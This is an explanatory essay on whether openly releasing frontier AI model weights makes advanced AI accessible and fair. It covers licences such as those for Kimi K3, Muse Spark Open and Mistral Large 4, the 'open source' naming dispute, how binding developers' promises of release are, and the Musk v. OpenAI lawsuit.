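# Would open release of frontier AI models make advanced AI accessible and fair?

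## What an open release is and what is claimed for it

In an open release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls or licenses, and outsiders can use it only as a service. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, a survey by the software analyst firm RedMonk, traces downloadable weights back to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model. Of the 96 models RedMonk now tracks, it classes 51 per cent as open in some way.

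### The claim and its five premises

In late July 2026 White House officials suggested banning American companies from using Chinese models, which include most of the best downloadable ones. Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, available as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, promoted the letter, and RedMonk counted 235 companies that had signed it by the end of the week.

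The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training one from scratch or paying for a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability available) for every small task. They expect competition among developers, and among sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications, to lower prices and spread the gains. In their view, customers who hold the weights keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also argue that relying on a few closed models is itself a security risk, because each is a single point of failure that can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas many teams can probe a model they have downloaded. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse.

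Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes the more political argument that advanced AI should not be held by a small number of companies, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

For open release to make advanced AI accessible and fair, five things have to be true:

1. Developers will release models.
2. They will release their strongest models.
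3. People will be able to run them.
4. The benefits will be fairly spread.
5. Control over advanced AI will become less concentrated.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. A developer may announce a model and never publish the weights, as happened with Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. It may also publish one model and keep back a better one. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026, but Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the company wants to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. A model that is free to download may need a rack of expensive processors to run. Even if everyone could run it, most of the profit might go to the few firms that already have the customers. Sharing the benefits widely and fairly would still not settle who decides what the next model can do and who may have it.

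The second premise matters much more to Zuckerberg's argument than to the letter. The signatories expect efficient, specialised models to do most of the work and would reserve frontier capability for the problems that need it, so much of their economic case holds even if developers don't release their best models. But if the worry is that a few companies will hold the most advanced AI, they will still hold it after releasing their second-best models. No signatory promises in the letter to release anything. OpenAI and Google signed it, and the best-performing American models, by RedMonk's account, are all closed. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is not among the signatories.

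### What is in the file

A large language model works by arithmetic. Software cuts the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition to get a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The stored numbers used in this arithmetic are the model's parameters. "Weights" now means either the parameters or the file that holds them. Training slowly adjusts the parameters until the model predicts well across a huge body of text. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, without changing its parameters.

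Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its weights are compressed to about four bits (half a byte) each, for a total of about 1.4 terabytes. The download is 1.56 terabytes, presumably because some weights take more space and it includes supporting files.

Nobody can read a file of weights like source code, because no line in it states a rule or a fact. The holder can still change how the model behaves by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own letters, or a law firm on its own contracts. Fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals that a developer has trained into the model, and the weights do not include the filters a developer puts around its own service. The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta gave the open version extra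 safety training to make it harder to misuse when someone runs it without guardrails.

Most of the large models in this debate are mixture-of-experts models. Much of the network is split into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component chooses a few of them for each token. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has 128 experts and uses four of them at each step, alongside one that is always on. According to news.at, roughly 52 billion of its approximately one trillion parameters are active at a time, or about 5 per cent. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion out of 816 billion, also about 5 per cent, and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion, a little under 4 per cent. Training determines what each expert handles, which need not match any subject a person would recognise, although heise online's *Mistral 3* describes each expert as answering questions in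 its own field.

The design makes a model need less computation than its total size suggests, because the arithmetic for each token depends on the active parameters. It reduces memory requirements much less, because the router may select any expert for the next token and the machine has to keep all of them readily available.

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. For AI models, it usually means paying to send text to a model on someone else's computers and getting text back. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens sent to Kimi K3 and $15 per million tokens returned. A model can be open and still be offered through an API. Developers can download Muse Spark Open from Hugging Face, the main public repository for model files, or use it through the APIs of hosting providers such as Groq and Together AI, which run the weights on their own hardware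 and sell access.

A model can behave differently in a company's app than when someone runs it from the weights. In *‘Open-Washing’ Is Everywhere in AI. Four Criteria Cut Through It*, Jasser (2026) asked Kimi K3 about the Tiananmen Square protest of 1989 and got a refusal. But he used Moonshot's own app, as he points out, and an app can block answers that the model itself would give. Moonshot had not yet published the weights at the time, so no outsider could tell whether the refusal came from the app or the model. Someone with the weights can run the model without the app and check.

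### What a developer can publish or withhold

Weights are one of several things a developer can release. To run a model, people also need inference code, which loads the weights and does the arithmetic. To recreate the model, or make a different one the same way, they would need the training code and the training data. Training also involves a good deal of know-how, including how the team cleaned the data, the order in which it used the data, and which attempts failed. A developer can describe this in detail, in outline, or not at all.

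Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4, shows that a release can include some parts of a model and omit others. The European Open Source AI Index, which records such releases item by item, lists two sets of weights for it, a base model from the end of the main training run and a version tuned to follow instructions. The licence was Apache 2.0, one of the most permissive in general use. The entry lists no training data for either the main run or the tuning, and the compilers found no training code and no paper. (The index contains mistakes, such as a model card link that leads to another company's model.) Moonshot disclosed more about its methods. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, it published the weights of Kimi K3 with a 47-page technical report on its training techniques, the obstacles it met and the infrastructure needed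 to run the model. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* notes that it withheld the complete training data and parts of the training process.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, placed the ways of releasing a model on a scale from closed to open. At the closed end, only the developer can use the model. The next levels are staged release, in which the developer lets in more people over time, then access through a website or app, access through an API, and downloadable weights. At the open end, everything is public, including the data and code. Each step towards openness lets outsiders examine more of the model and gives the developer less control over how they use it. A model can also move along the scale. Mistral, for example, offered Large 4 through its API on 6 October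 2026 and published the weights on 29 October.

The move to downloadable weights differs from the earlier ones in that the developer cannot reverse it. A company can immediately cut off an API customer, but it cannot recall a file from the people who have copied it.

In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open source software for more than two decades, published an Open Source AI Definition that falls near the most open end of this scale. It applies four freedoms from software to AI, allowing anyone to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. To make this possible, a developer must supply the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the training data for others to understand and recreate the system. The definition does not require the data themselves. Jasser and his co-authors set a stricter standard, under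 which the training data, architecture, training code and weights must all be released under licences that permit unrestricted use. Very few models meet it. They name the Allen Institute's OLMo, EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX and LLM360's K2, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) grants that weights alone are immediately useful because they free an adopter from a particular vendor, but objects that a developer's unpublished decisions about data and training become everyone's defaults. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, so a few teams make those decisions for a very large number of users. Someone who fine-tunes a model can try to reduce a bias they have noticed, but without the training data it is much harder to find out where the bias came from or what else came with it.

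### What the licences allow

Someone who has a model's file still needs permission to use it, which comes in a licence. The licences on the big models of 2026 differ mostly in how they treat selling access to the model as a hosted service.

The simplest terms come from ordinary software. The short MIT licence lets anyone "deal in the Software without restriction", which includes copying, changing, distributing and selling it, as long as they keep the copyright and permission notice with every copy. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* contains this wording because Moonshot based its Kimi K2 licence on the MIT licence. Apache 2.0 is longer. It also requires people to mark the files they have changed, and it adds a patent licence that ends for anyone who sues over patents in the work. Neither licence sets a revenue threshold, bans particular uses or restricts hosting. DeepSeek,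 another Chinese developer, releases its models on terms like these.

Moonshot AI kept the MIT grant for Kimi K3 but added conditions. The main one concerns "Model as a Service" businesses, which give third parties access to inference or fine-tuning with meaningful control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it or any affiliate runs such a business and the whole group's revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3, exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. Without that agreement, the company may not use K3 for any commercial purpose, including in products unrelated to its hosting business. Purely internal use is exempt, and so is use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners. Products that only embed the model in particular features do not count as Model as a Service.

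The licence's second condition is that any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in *monthly* revenue, must display "Kimi K3" prominently on its interface. The only uses the licence bans are illegal ones.

Meta chose the same figure, $20 million, for Muse Spark Open. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, a business must notify Meta and sign a commercial licence before it offers the model, or outputs derived from it, through an API or hosted service if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above that figure over the previous 12 months. Smaller users pay nothing. Developers may also distil the model, which means training smaller models on its answers.

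Mistral released Large 3 under an Apache licence, but Large 4 comes under the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified MIT licence that permits further training and commercial use. Offering the model to others as a service requires a commercial licence from Mistral. The news.at report, which draws on the model card, mentions no exemption for hosts with revenue below a certain level.

| | Muse Spark Open | Kimi K3 | Mistral Large 4 | MIT |
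|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and altering it in-house | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Selling access as a hosted service | Agreement with Meta for larger firms | Agreement with Moonshot for larger firms | Commercial licence from Mistral | Free |
| Threshold for that duty | $20 million a year, affiliates included | $20 million a year, affiliates included | None reported | Not applicable |
| Naming duty | None reported | Display "Kimi K3" on very large products | None reported | Keep the notice |
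| Banned uses | None reported | Unlawful use | None reported | None |

The press accounts of the Muse and Mistral terms concentrate on the commercial clauses, so "none reported" in the table is weaker than "none".

In *Kimi's Tightrope*, Graham and Xu call the $20 million threshold "comically low" for cloud computing, because almost every platform that resells models is already above it, from Amazon Web Services down to the small firms that rent out processors. They are not hostile to the clause, since a model like K3 is expensive to train and other companies have until now collected part of the revenue from models that Chinese developers gave away. But they also see a new risk for Moonshot, because the American government can regulate hosts that must sign a contract with a Chinese company. By comparison, Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 required a separate licence only for companies with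 more than 700 million users, so it affected a few very large companies but not ordinary hosting providers.

Terms also change from one version to the next. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these releases, notes that the Kimi K2 licence of July 2025 added only the naming duty to the MIT text, and that Moonshot no longer describes the K3 licence as "modified MIT". Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a commercially restrictive licence. In both cases the newer or larger model has the stricter terms. Someone who downloaded Mistral Large 3 still has it under Apache 2.0, which is irrevocable, but has no right to its successor on the same terms.

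Courts may not enforce all of this. RedMonk notes that the law has not settled whether copyright applies to weights. If it does not, a licence based on copyright would have little legal basis, and the developer would have to argue breach of contract or something similar. The Linux Foundation drafted its OpenMDW licence partly to address this problem. Mondaq's *AI Drives Need For New Open Source Licenses* explains that the licence grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law, and covers weights, data, code and documentation. Its main requirement is to pass on the licence and the original notices.

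Grok 2.5 is harder to classify. Elon Musk's company xAI put the weights on Hugging Face in August 2025, so the model is open-weight in the plain sense, but xAI wrote its own licence. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reports that the licence limits commercial derivatives and quotes the engineer Tim Kellogg, who found it "custom with some anti-competitive terms". Moonshot and Meta's hosting clauses leave people free to build on the weights and require a contract from those who resell access on a large scale. A clause against competing work restricts what anyone may make from the model, however small they are. Llama 2 had one too, since Meta forbade its use in training other models. For people who value open release because it lets newcomers challenge established developers, such a clause removes much of the point, even though the weights are just as easy to download.

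### One model, three downloaders

Suppose a hospital, a start-up and a cloud company each download Muse Spark Open on the same day.

The hospital's revenue is far above the $20 million threshold, but that matters only if it sells access to the model. It can fine-tune the weights on its own records, use the result to draft discharge letters, and keep patient data on site, all without telling Meta. (Privacy law and medical device rules apply as they would to any other software.) If the hospital group then offers its tuned version to independent clinics through an API, it is selling access and needs Meta's agreement first. A symptom checker on the hospital's website is a less clear case. Under Moonshot's licence, it would probably count as a product with the model embedded in a feature, so the hosting clause wouldn't apply. Meta's terms, as reported, extend to "derivative outputs" offered through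 an API or hosted service, which might cover the symptom checker.

The start-up takes in $3 million a year. It can do everything the hospital can, and it can also sell access to the model over an API without paying a fee or signing an agreement. This permission ends when its revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. It could also end immediately if a large company bought the start-up, because the revenue of affiliates counts. If the start-up had chosen Mistral Large 4, it would have needed a commercial licence before offering hosted access to its first customer, while a model under the MIT licence would never have required one.

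The cloud company may download the weights, test them and let its own staff use them, but it must notify Meta and sign a contract before it can sell access, which is its business. Meta does not seem to want to keep hosts out, since it named several API providers when it launched the model, including Baseten, Fireworks AI and Groq. But the reported terms do not oblige Meta to sign with every host or to offer them all the same price. This also affects the hospital and the start-up, because if they lack the machines to run 816 billion parameters, they will rent the model from a host, and the larger hosts offer it by agreement with Meta.

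### The dispute over the words "open source"

Developers and journalists often call all these models open source. Musk promised to make Grok 3 "open source". According to The Indian Express, Moonshot promised an open-source licence for Kimi K3 before it published the custom one. Critics have objected since at least 2023, when researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands called Meta's use of the term for Llama 2 misleading.

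They object to restrictive licences and to missing material. A licence that requires large hosts to negotiate, or forbids training a rival model, does not let everyone use the model for any purpose. Even with a faultless licence, a model falls short of the 2024 definition if its developer publishes neither the training code nor an adequate account of the data. Mistral Large 3, for example, has an Apache licence, but its entries for data and code are blank. Of the ten most used models in a 2026 report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, half carry a licence that the Open Source Initiative has approved. The Initiative says this does not show that any of them meets the definition.

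Joelle Pineau, who then led Meta's AI research, gave the other side in a 2023 interview with The Verge, preserved in SoylentNews' *Meta's AI research head wants open source licensing to change*. She argued that limited openness strikes a necessary balance between the benefits of sharing and the cost to Meta's business, though she did not claim that Llama 2 met the standard. She also argued that the standard licences fit models badly. A model takes in vast amounts of outside data, so its users may face copyright claims that the old licences were not written to cover. Some people in the industry went further and called pure open source a philosophical question that developers do not much care about. Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's executive director, agreed with Pineau that the licences it had approved might fall short for AI.

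The Initiative has since written its definition for AI, and in August 2026 the Linux Foundation submitted OpenMDW for approval as an open source licence. The discussion ran past 90 messages, and RedMonk thinks objections to the licence's triggers and definitions may still prevent its approval.

The critics have the stronger argument about the word itself. Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 all fail the 2024 definition on their hosting clauses alone, regardless of what data they release, and much of the industry now says "open-weight" instead. Meta and Mistral use that term for their new models, as do the signatories of the July letter. Pineau's defence is stronger on usefulness. The hospital that wants to keep its records in-house needs the weights and the inference code, but would have no use for several trillion tokens of training text.

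The difference between open source and open weights matters for the security argument. The signatories of the letter that Microsoft published argue from open source software, which they believe showed that transparency can be safer than secrecy. Anyone can read the code of such software, find a fault, fix it and rebuild the program. Outsiders who have only a model's weights can test it far more thoroughly than an API would allow, and can retrain it when they find something wrong, but they cannot look up why it behaves as it does or check whether somebody planted something in the training data. The comparison therefore supports part of the signatories' argument, and would support more of it if developers also published the training code and an account of the data.

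Developers in the European Union have a legal as well as a reputational reason to want their licences counted as free and open. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, exempts providers of general-purpose models released under such licences from some duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

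## What a promise of open release commits a developer to

Until a model is available to download, outsiders have only the developer's word that it will be, and developers' commitments vary widely in strength. Within about four months in 2026, Meta went from hoping to publish future versions of Muse Spark to naming the version it would publish.

### Four kinds of statement

The weakest kind of promise is an aspiration, in which the developer describes what it would like to happen. When Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model on 8 April 2026, it wrote in its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), "We hope to open-source future versions of the model". Nobody could show that Meta had broken this promise, because the company could still have hoped for an open version even if none had appeared.

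A developer can state an intention with conditions, saying what it plans to do but reserving a reason to change its mind. For example, in Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence* of 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, should be shared as broadly as possible, but that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because such systems would raise new safety concerns. Meta decides for itself when those concerns are serious enough to withhold a model. If it does withhold one, an outsider can't easily tell whether the model was too risky or the company lost interest in releasing it.

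A dated promise about a named model is different because people can check it. In August 2025, as xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, Musk posted that Grok 3 "will be made open source in about 6 months". Anyone could check in February 2026 whether the weights had been released. The word "about" made the date slightly flexible, and "open source" left much more room for interpretation, given the licence xAI had just put on Grok 2.5. But being able to check whether a developer has kept a promise doesn't enable anyone to enforce it.

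Somebody else can enforce a binding duty to release, usually in court. Software licences have imposed duties like this for decades. Under version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which covers the core of the Linux operating system, a company that distributes a modified program "must cause" the whole work to be licensed to everyone on the same terms. A phone maker that ships an altered Linux therefore owes people the source code, even if its managers no longer favour openness. The duty applies only to companies that distribute the program, though. A company that runs the modified program on its own servers for customers to use over the internet owes them nothing under that licence, and developers of closed AI models serve their customers this way.

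The closest thing to a binding promise of open release in frontier AI is probably a sentence in the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI's founders filed in Delaware in December 2015. They wrote that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Directors legally have to respect the certificate, but "seek to" and "when applicable" leave most of the judgement to them.

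### Five questions to put to a statement

How much a developer has promised depends on which model and version it means, when it will release them, under what licence and on what conditions. Meta made two statements about open release on 10 August 2026. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said separately that the company would release "an open weight version of Muse Spark 1.2", according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*.

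| | Zuckerberg's essay | Wang's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | "Some" models | Muse Spark |
| Which version? | Not stated | 1.2, in an open-weight version that may differ from the one Meta sells |
| By when? | "Soon" | In the near future |
| Under what licence? | Not stated, beyond "open source" | Not stated, beyond "open weight" |
| Subject to what conditions? | Safety criteria that Meta's independent directors approve | None reported, though the same criteria would apply |

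Meta could keep the essay's promise almost at once. On the same day, it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller series that it had distilled from the closed Muse Spark, as Fortune (2026) reported. If Meta had stopped there, Zuckerberg could fairly have said that he had kept his word, but Wang could not have, because he had named a larger model.

Reporters disagreed about what Meta had promised. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) described Glimmer as nearly identical to Muse Spark and reported that Muse Spark itself "will remain closed". Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, reported that Meta also intended to publish weights for a version of the more powerful Muse Spark. The accounts could both be right if the first describes the service Meta sells and the second describes a separate weights file.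 A developer deciding in August whether to wait for those weights would have needed to know whether Meta planned to publish them.

Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October, a little over nine weeks later. It built the model from version 1.2, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reports that Meta had announced two newer closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, three days before the release. Naming a version lets outsiders check whether the developer delivered, but the model gets older while they wait for it.

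Meta also largely controlled the conditions. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) reports Meta's statement that the model had passed release criteria drawn from the company's own scaling framework. Under the plan in Zuckerberg's essay, the independent directors have the power to approve those criteria and review each release against them, which gives some protection against a chief executive who wants to publish something dangerous. The plan gives nobody outside Meta a way to insist that the company publish a model that has passed.

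### Why a sincere promise can lapse

A developer that promises open release benefits early, while much of the cost comes later. The promise attracts researchers who want outsiders to use their work, programmers who build tools around the expected model, and officials who like the idea of an alternative to the market leaders. By the time the weights are due, the developer has hired the researchers and enjoyed the goodwill, but it still has to give up the money it could earn by keeping the model to itself.

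Economists call this problem time inconsistency. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government that picks the best policy afresh at each date can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. Patents are one of their examples. Before an invention exists, the government wants to promise the inventor a monopoly to encourage the work. Afterwards the public would gain if everybody could copy the invention, so even a government that made the promise sincerely has a reason to break it. Inventors who expect this invent less. An AI developer has the reverse problem, since it may sincerely promise to share a model before building it but have reason to keep a monopoly afterwards.

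In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often gain by giving up their freedom to back out of a promise, because others then have reason to believe it. One of his examples is a company's legal "right" to be sued. Without it, the company could hardly borrow money, because a lender would have no way to collect. A promise is a credible commitment if the promiser will still have reason to keep it, or be forced to keep it, when the time comes. An AI executive who posts a promise on a company blog has usually not given anybody the power to enforce it.

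### A condition for release

Suppose a developer has promised to publish a model and the date has come. It will probably go ahead if

*G* + *R* > *L* + *H*

*G* is what the developer gains from releasing the model, such as outside improvements, recruits and pressure on its rivals' prices. *R* is the damage to its reputation that it avoids by keeping its promise to release. *L* is the revenue it loses when customers run the weights themselves or go to another host, minus what it saves on computing by no longer serving them. *H* is expected liability, the chance of a costly lawsuit or penalty over the release multiplied by what it would cost the developer.

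The numbers below are invented, in millions of dollars. They are for the same developer at two dates.

| | While behind | Once it leads |
|---|---|---|
| *G*, gains from release | 300 | 100 |
| *R*, reputational cost of breaking the promise | 50 | 150 |
| *L*, lost revenue | 40 | 900 |
| *H*, expected liability | 30 (1% chance of 3,000) | 100 (2% chance of 5,000) |
| *G* + *R* | 350 | 250 |
| *L* + *H* | 70 | 1,000 |
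| Decision | Release | Withhold |

While the developer is behind, few customers will pay for its model, so it loses little by giving the model away, and it badly needs outside interest. Once it leads, customers pay well for access, so a free copy would mostly undercut its own prices. A more capable model may also do more harm if misused. In the example, the damage to the developer's reputation from breaking its promise triples, assuming more people now rely on that promise. The damage would have to reach 900 to change the decision.

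The promise makes no difference in either column. The developer that is behind would release anyway, since 300 is more than 70, and the leader withholds despite having promised. A promise changes the outcome only when *L* + *H* exceeds *G* by less than *R*. If the developer had just drawn level with its rivals, for instance, the numbers might be 200 for *G*, 100 for *R*, 220 for *L* and 40 for *H*. It would then release because of its promise, since *G* + *R* is 300 and *L* + *H* is 260. Without the promise it would withhold, since *G* alone is only 200. Because a company that is behind would release with or without a promise, its releases during that time are weak evidence of what it will do in the lead.

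The developer can also influence these quantities. Leaving some of the five questions unanswered lowers *R*. For example, a company that promised "some" models can publish a small one and lose very little face. Waiting lowers *L*, because an older model earns less once the company has a better one to sell. A licence that makes large hosting providers sign an agreement first also lowers *L*. A company with a paid service is therefore likely to publish its second-best model, somewhat late, with restrictions on hosts. Muse Spark Open fits that description closely. But the model's extra safety training also takes time, and the condition can't show how much of the delay was commercial.

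People who run AI companies can act on conviction as well as financial interest. Zuckerberg controls Meta and may value openness for its own sake. In that case *G* is larger than a financial analyst would think, and Meta might release a model at a loss. But outsiders can't measure his conviction, and he can change his mind, so it doesn't help much in predicting a release. The condition also leaves out harm to other people that never leads to a lawsuit or fine against the developer. A developer may withhold a model because of that harm, even if release would be profitable.

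### Why companies give models away

Releasing weights is a reasonable strategy for a company trying to catch up. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), doubters argued in July 2024 that Meta had embraced open source because it came late to AI and wanted to open up the field with a free, powerful model. In August 2026 Fortune gave a similar account of Meta's return to open weights. The company had to reassure investors that it was still competitive, and openness set it apart from rivals who keep their best systems closed.

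A company may also want to lower the price of something its rivals sell. Two products are complements if people buy more of one when the other gets cheaper. Printers and ink are complements, so a company that sells ink benefits when printers get cheaper. Meta makes most of its money from advertising in its apps, and cheap AI models could improve those apps, whoever made the models. According to NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model*, Meta lacked a large cloud business like those through which Microsoft and Google sell AI to other companies. It hoped instead that companies without their own AI would build on its models, giving it influence like Google's over phones through Android.

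Nvidia sells the processors that run AI models, so it gains when people run more models, and it has little revenue from model access to lose. Its reasons for supporting open release should last as long as it makes its money from chips. Cloud companies have mixed motives. They can rent out computers to run any open-weight model, but Google also sells access to its own closed models, and Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI.

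### Zuckerberg's 2024 rationale and Meta's paid API

In an open letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg argued that openness would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from gathering in a few companies. He also explained why it made sense for Meta. After years under the rules and fees that Apple imposes on apps, the company did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system. He argued that AI was so competitive that Meta would not lose a great advantage by giving away any one model. He also wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so releasing Llama, Meta's model family at the time, did not undercut its revenue as it would for a closed developer. In the terms of the condition above, *G* was large and *L* was close to zero.

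Two years later, in July 2026, Meta began selling public access to Muse Spark 1.1 through an API, the first time it had charged businesses to use one of its models (Quartz, 2026). It charged $1.25 per million tokens sent and $4.25 per million returned, which Zuckerberg put at roughly a quarter of what OpenAI and Anthropic charge for comparable models. A customer that sends a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back pays $2,100. If that customer instead downloads the weights and runs the model itself, Meta receives no money, though Meta also avoids the computing cost.

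By releasing a model's weights, Meta stands to lose data as well as money. Meta's developer documentation describes a "contributor" tier that gives customers a heavy discount for letting the company train future models on their prompts and the answers. Someone who runs the weights on their own hardware doesn't send Meta that data.

By August 2026 Zuckerberg also seemed to value being ahead more. In his essay that month he wrote that "even a two-month advantage" is "incredibly valuable", because competitors copy innovations within months and people want the most advanced model. He was mainly arguing against policies that would slow American developers. But if a two-month lead is worth that much to a country's developers, it is presumably worth something to Meta, and Meta gives up more by releasing its latest model than the 2024 letter suggests.

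The dates don't fit a simple story in which the API ended Meta's openness. Meta moved away from open weights in April, when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model and gave only selected partners API access, in a private preview. *Life After Llama* covers this change. Griffin and Wagner report that Meta had spent the previous year or so shifting towards proprietary models it could charge for, so the plan to sell access may well have come before the decision to close the model. In August, a month after it started charging the public, Meta resumed publishing weights.

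A company can sell access to its models and still release them openly if the sales are small compared with the gains from release. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes Meta's new role as a low-cost competitor, and a company competing on price probably has thin margins to protect. But Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that release costs Meta almost no revenue, which was a reason to expect Meta to keep releasing models without weighing each decision. Since July 2026, Meta has had API sales to weigh against each release. If those sales grow, his 2024 reasoning will favour keeping more models closed.

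### OpenAI's founding commitments

OpenAI went to trial over its founding promises, whereas Meta never had to defend its statements about openness in court. OpenAI's case is therefore the best available test of how far the law can hold a developer to such promises.

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of its founders, wrote in the launch announcement that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world. This is an aspiration, since a laboratory can encourage publication and still withhold a given model. The sentence about open source in the certificate of incorporation is somewhat firmer.

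Within weeks, the founders were discussing a move away from openness. On 2 January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk, Brockman and Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that as they got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, in response to Musk's first lawsuit.

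This is a very clear example of time inconsistency, because openness helped with hiring at the start and a founder expected it to make less sense later. The email weakens any claim by Musk that his colleagues promised him permanent openness. But recruits and members of the public who had read only the announcement had no warning that openness might decrease.

Sutskever also distinguished sharing the benefits of AI from publishing the technology, and other developers can do the same. In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg promises that everyone will have "free or affordable access" to Meta's tools. Meta could keep that promise through its own apps without publishing any weights.

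### What the Musk litigation decided

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left in 2018. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024, alleging that OpenAI had broken a founding agreement and asking the court to order it to make its research and technology available to the public. He withdrew that suit in June 2024, before a judge had ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so the court never decided the request that most directly raised a duty to publish. He filed a new suit in federal court in August.

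The 2026 trial was about whether OpenAI's leaders had wrongly turned a charity into a business. Musk's main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted more than $130 billion paid back to OpenAI's nonprofit arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the company's restructuring. None of these remedies would have required OpenAI to publish model weights.

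On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found unanimously that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. Once the main claims had failed, the claims that Microsoft had aided OpenAI also failed as a matter of law.

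The verdict was about timing, specifically when Musk knew enough to sue, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Gulf News' *Statute of limitations* (2026) explains that the jurors did not reach the merits. The verdict also did not depend on standing, or whether Musk was a proper person to bring the case. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that his donations came with no commitment to remain a nonprofit. That may be correct, but the jury did not decide it.

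Both sides claimed more than the verdict supports. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury had found Musk's account of the company's origins not credible, although it had ruled only on the deadline. Musk correctly said that nobody had ruled on the merits, but he also said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Lawyers quoted by Gulf News thought he had little chance. If he wins, the dispute over the charity would resume, but a court would still have no particular reason to decide whether OpenAI must publish its models.

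The result did not test the certificate's sentence about open source, but it shows how hard such a sentence would be to enforce. Companies tend to become less open gradually, and the time limit for suing can run out while outsiders still assume they are acting in good faith. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API in 2020, so anyone who sued now on the theory that the certificate requires publication would have to explain why they waited. They would also need standing, which a programmer who simply wants the weights is unlikely to have, because American law leaves the supervision of charities mainly to state attorneys general.

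A programmer who had relied on an ordinary company's promise would need a different argument, most likely promissory estoppel. Under this doctrine, a court may enforce a promise without a contract if the promise was clear and someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. Musk included such a claim in the state lawsuit he withdrew. A start-up that bought hardware in August 2026 to run Muse Spark 1.2 could at least have told a court that Wang had named the model and version, whereas a promise of "some open source models soon" would have given it almost nothing to cite.

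## How past promises of open release turned out

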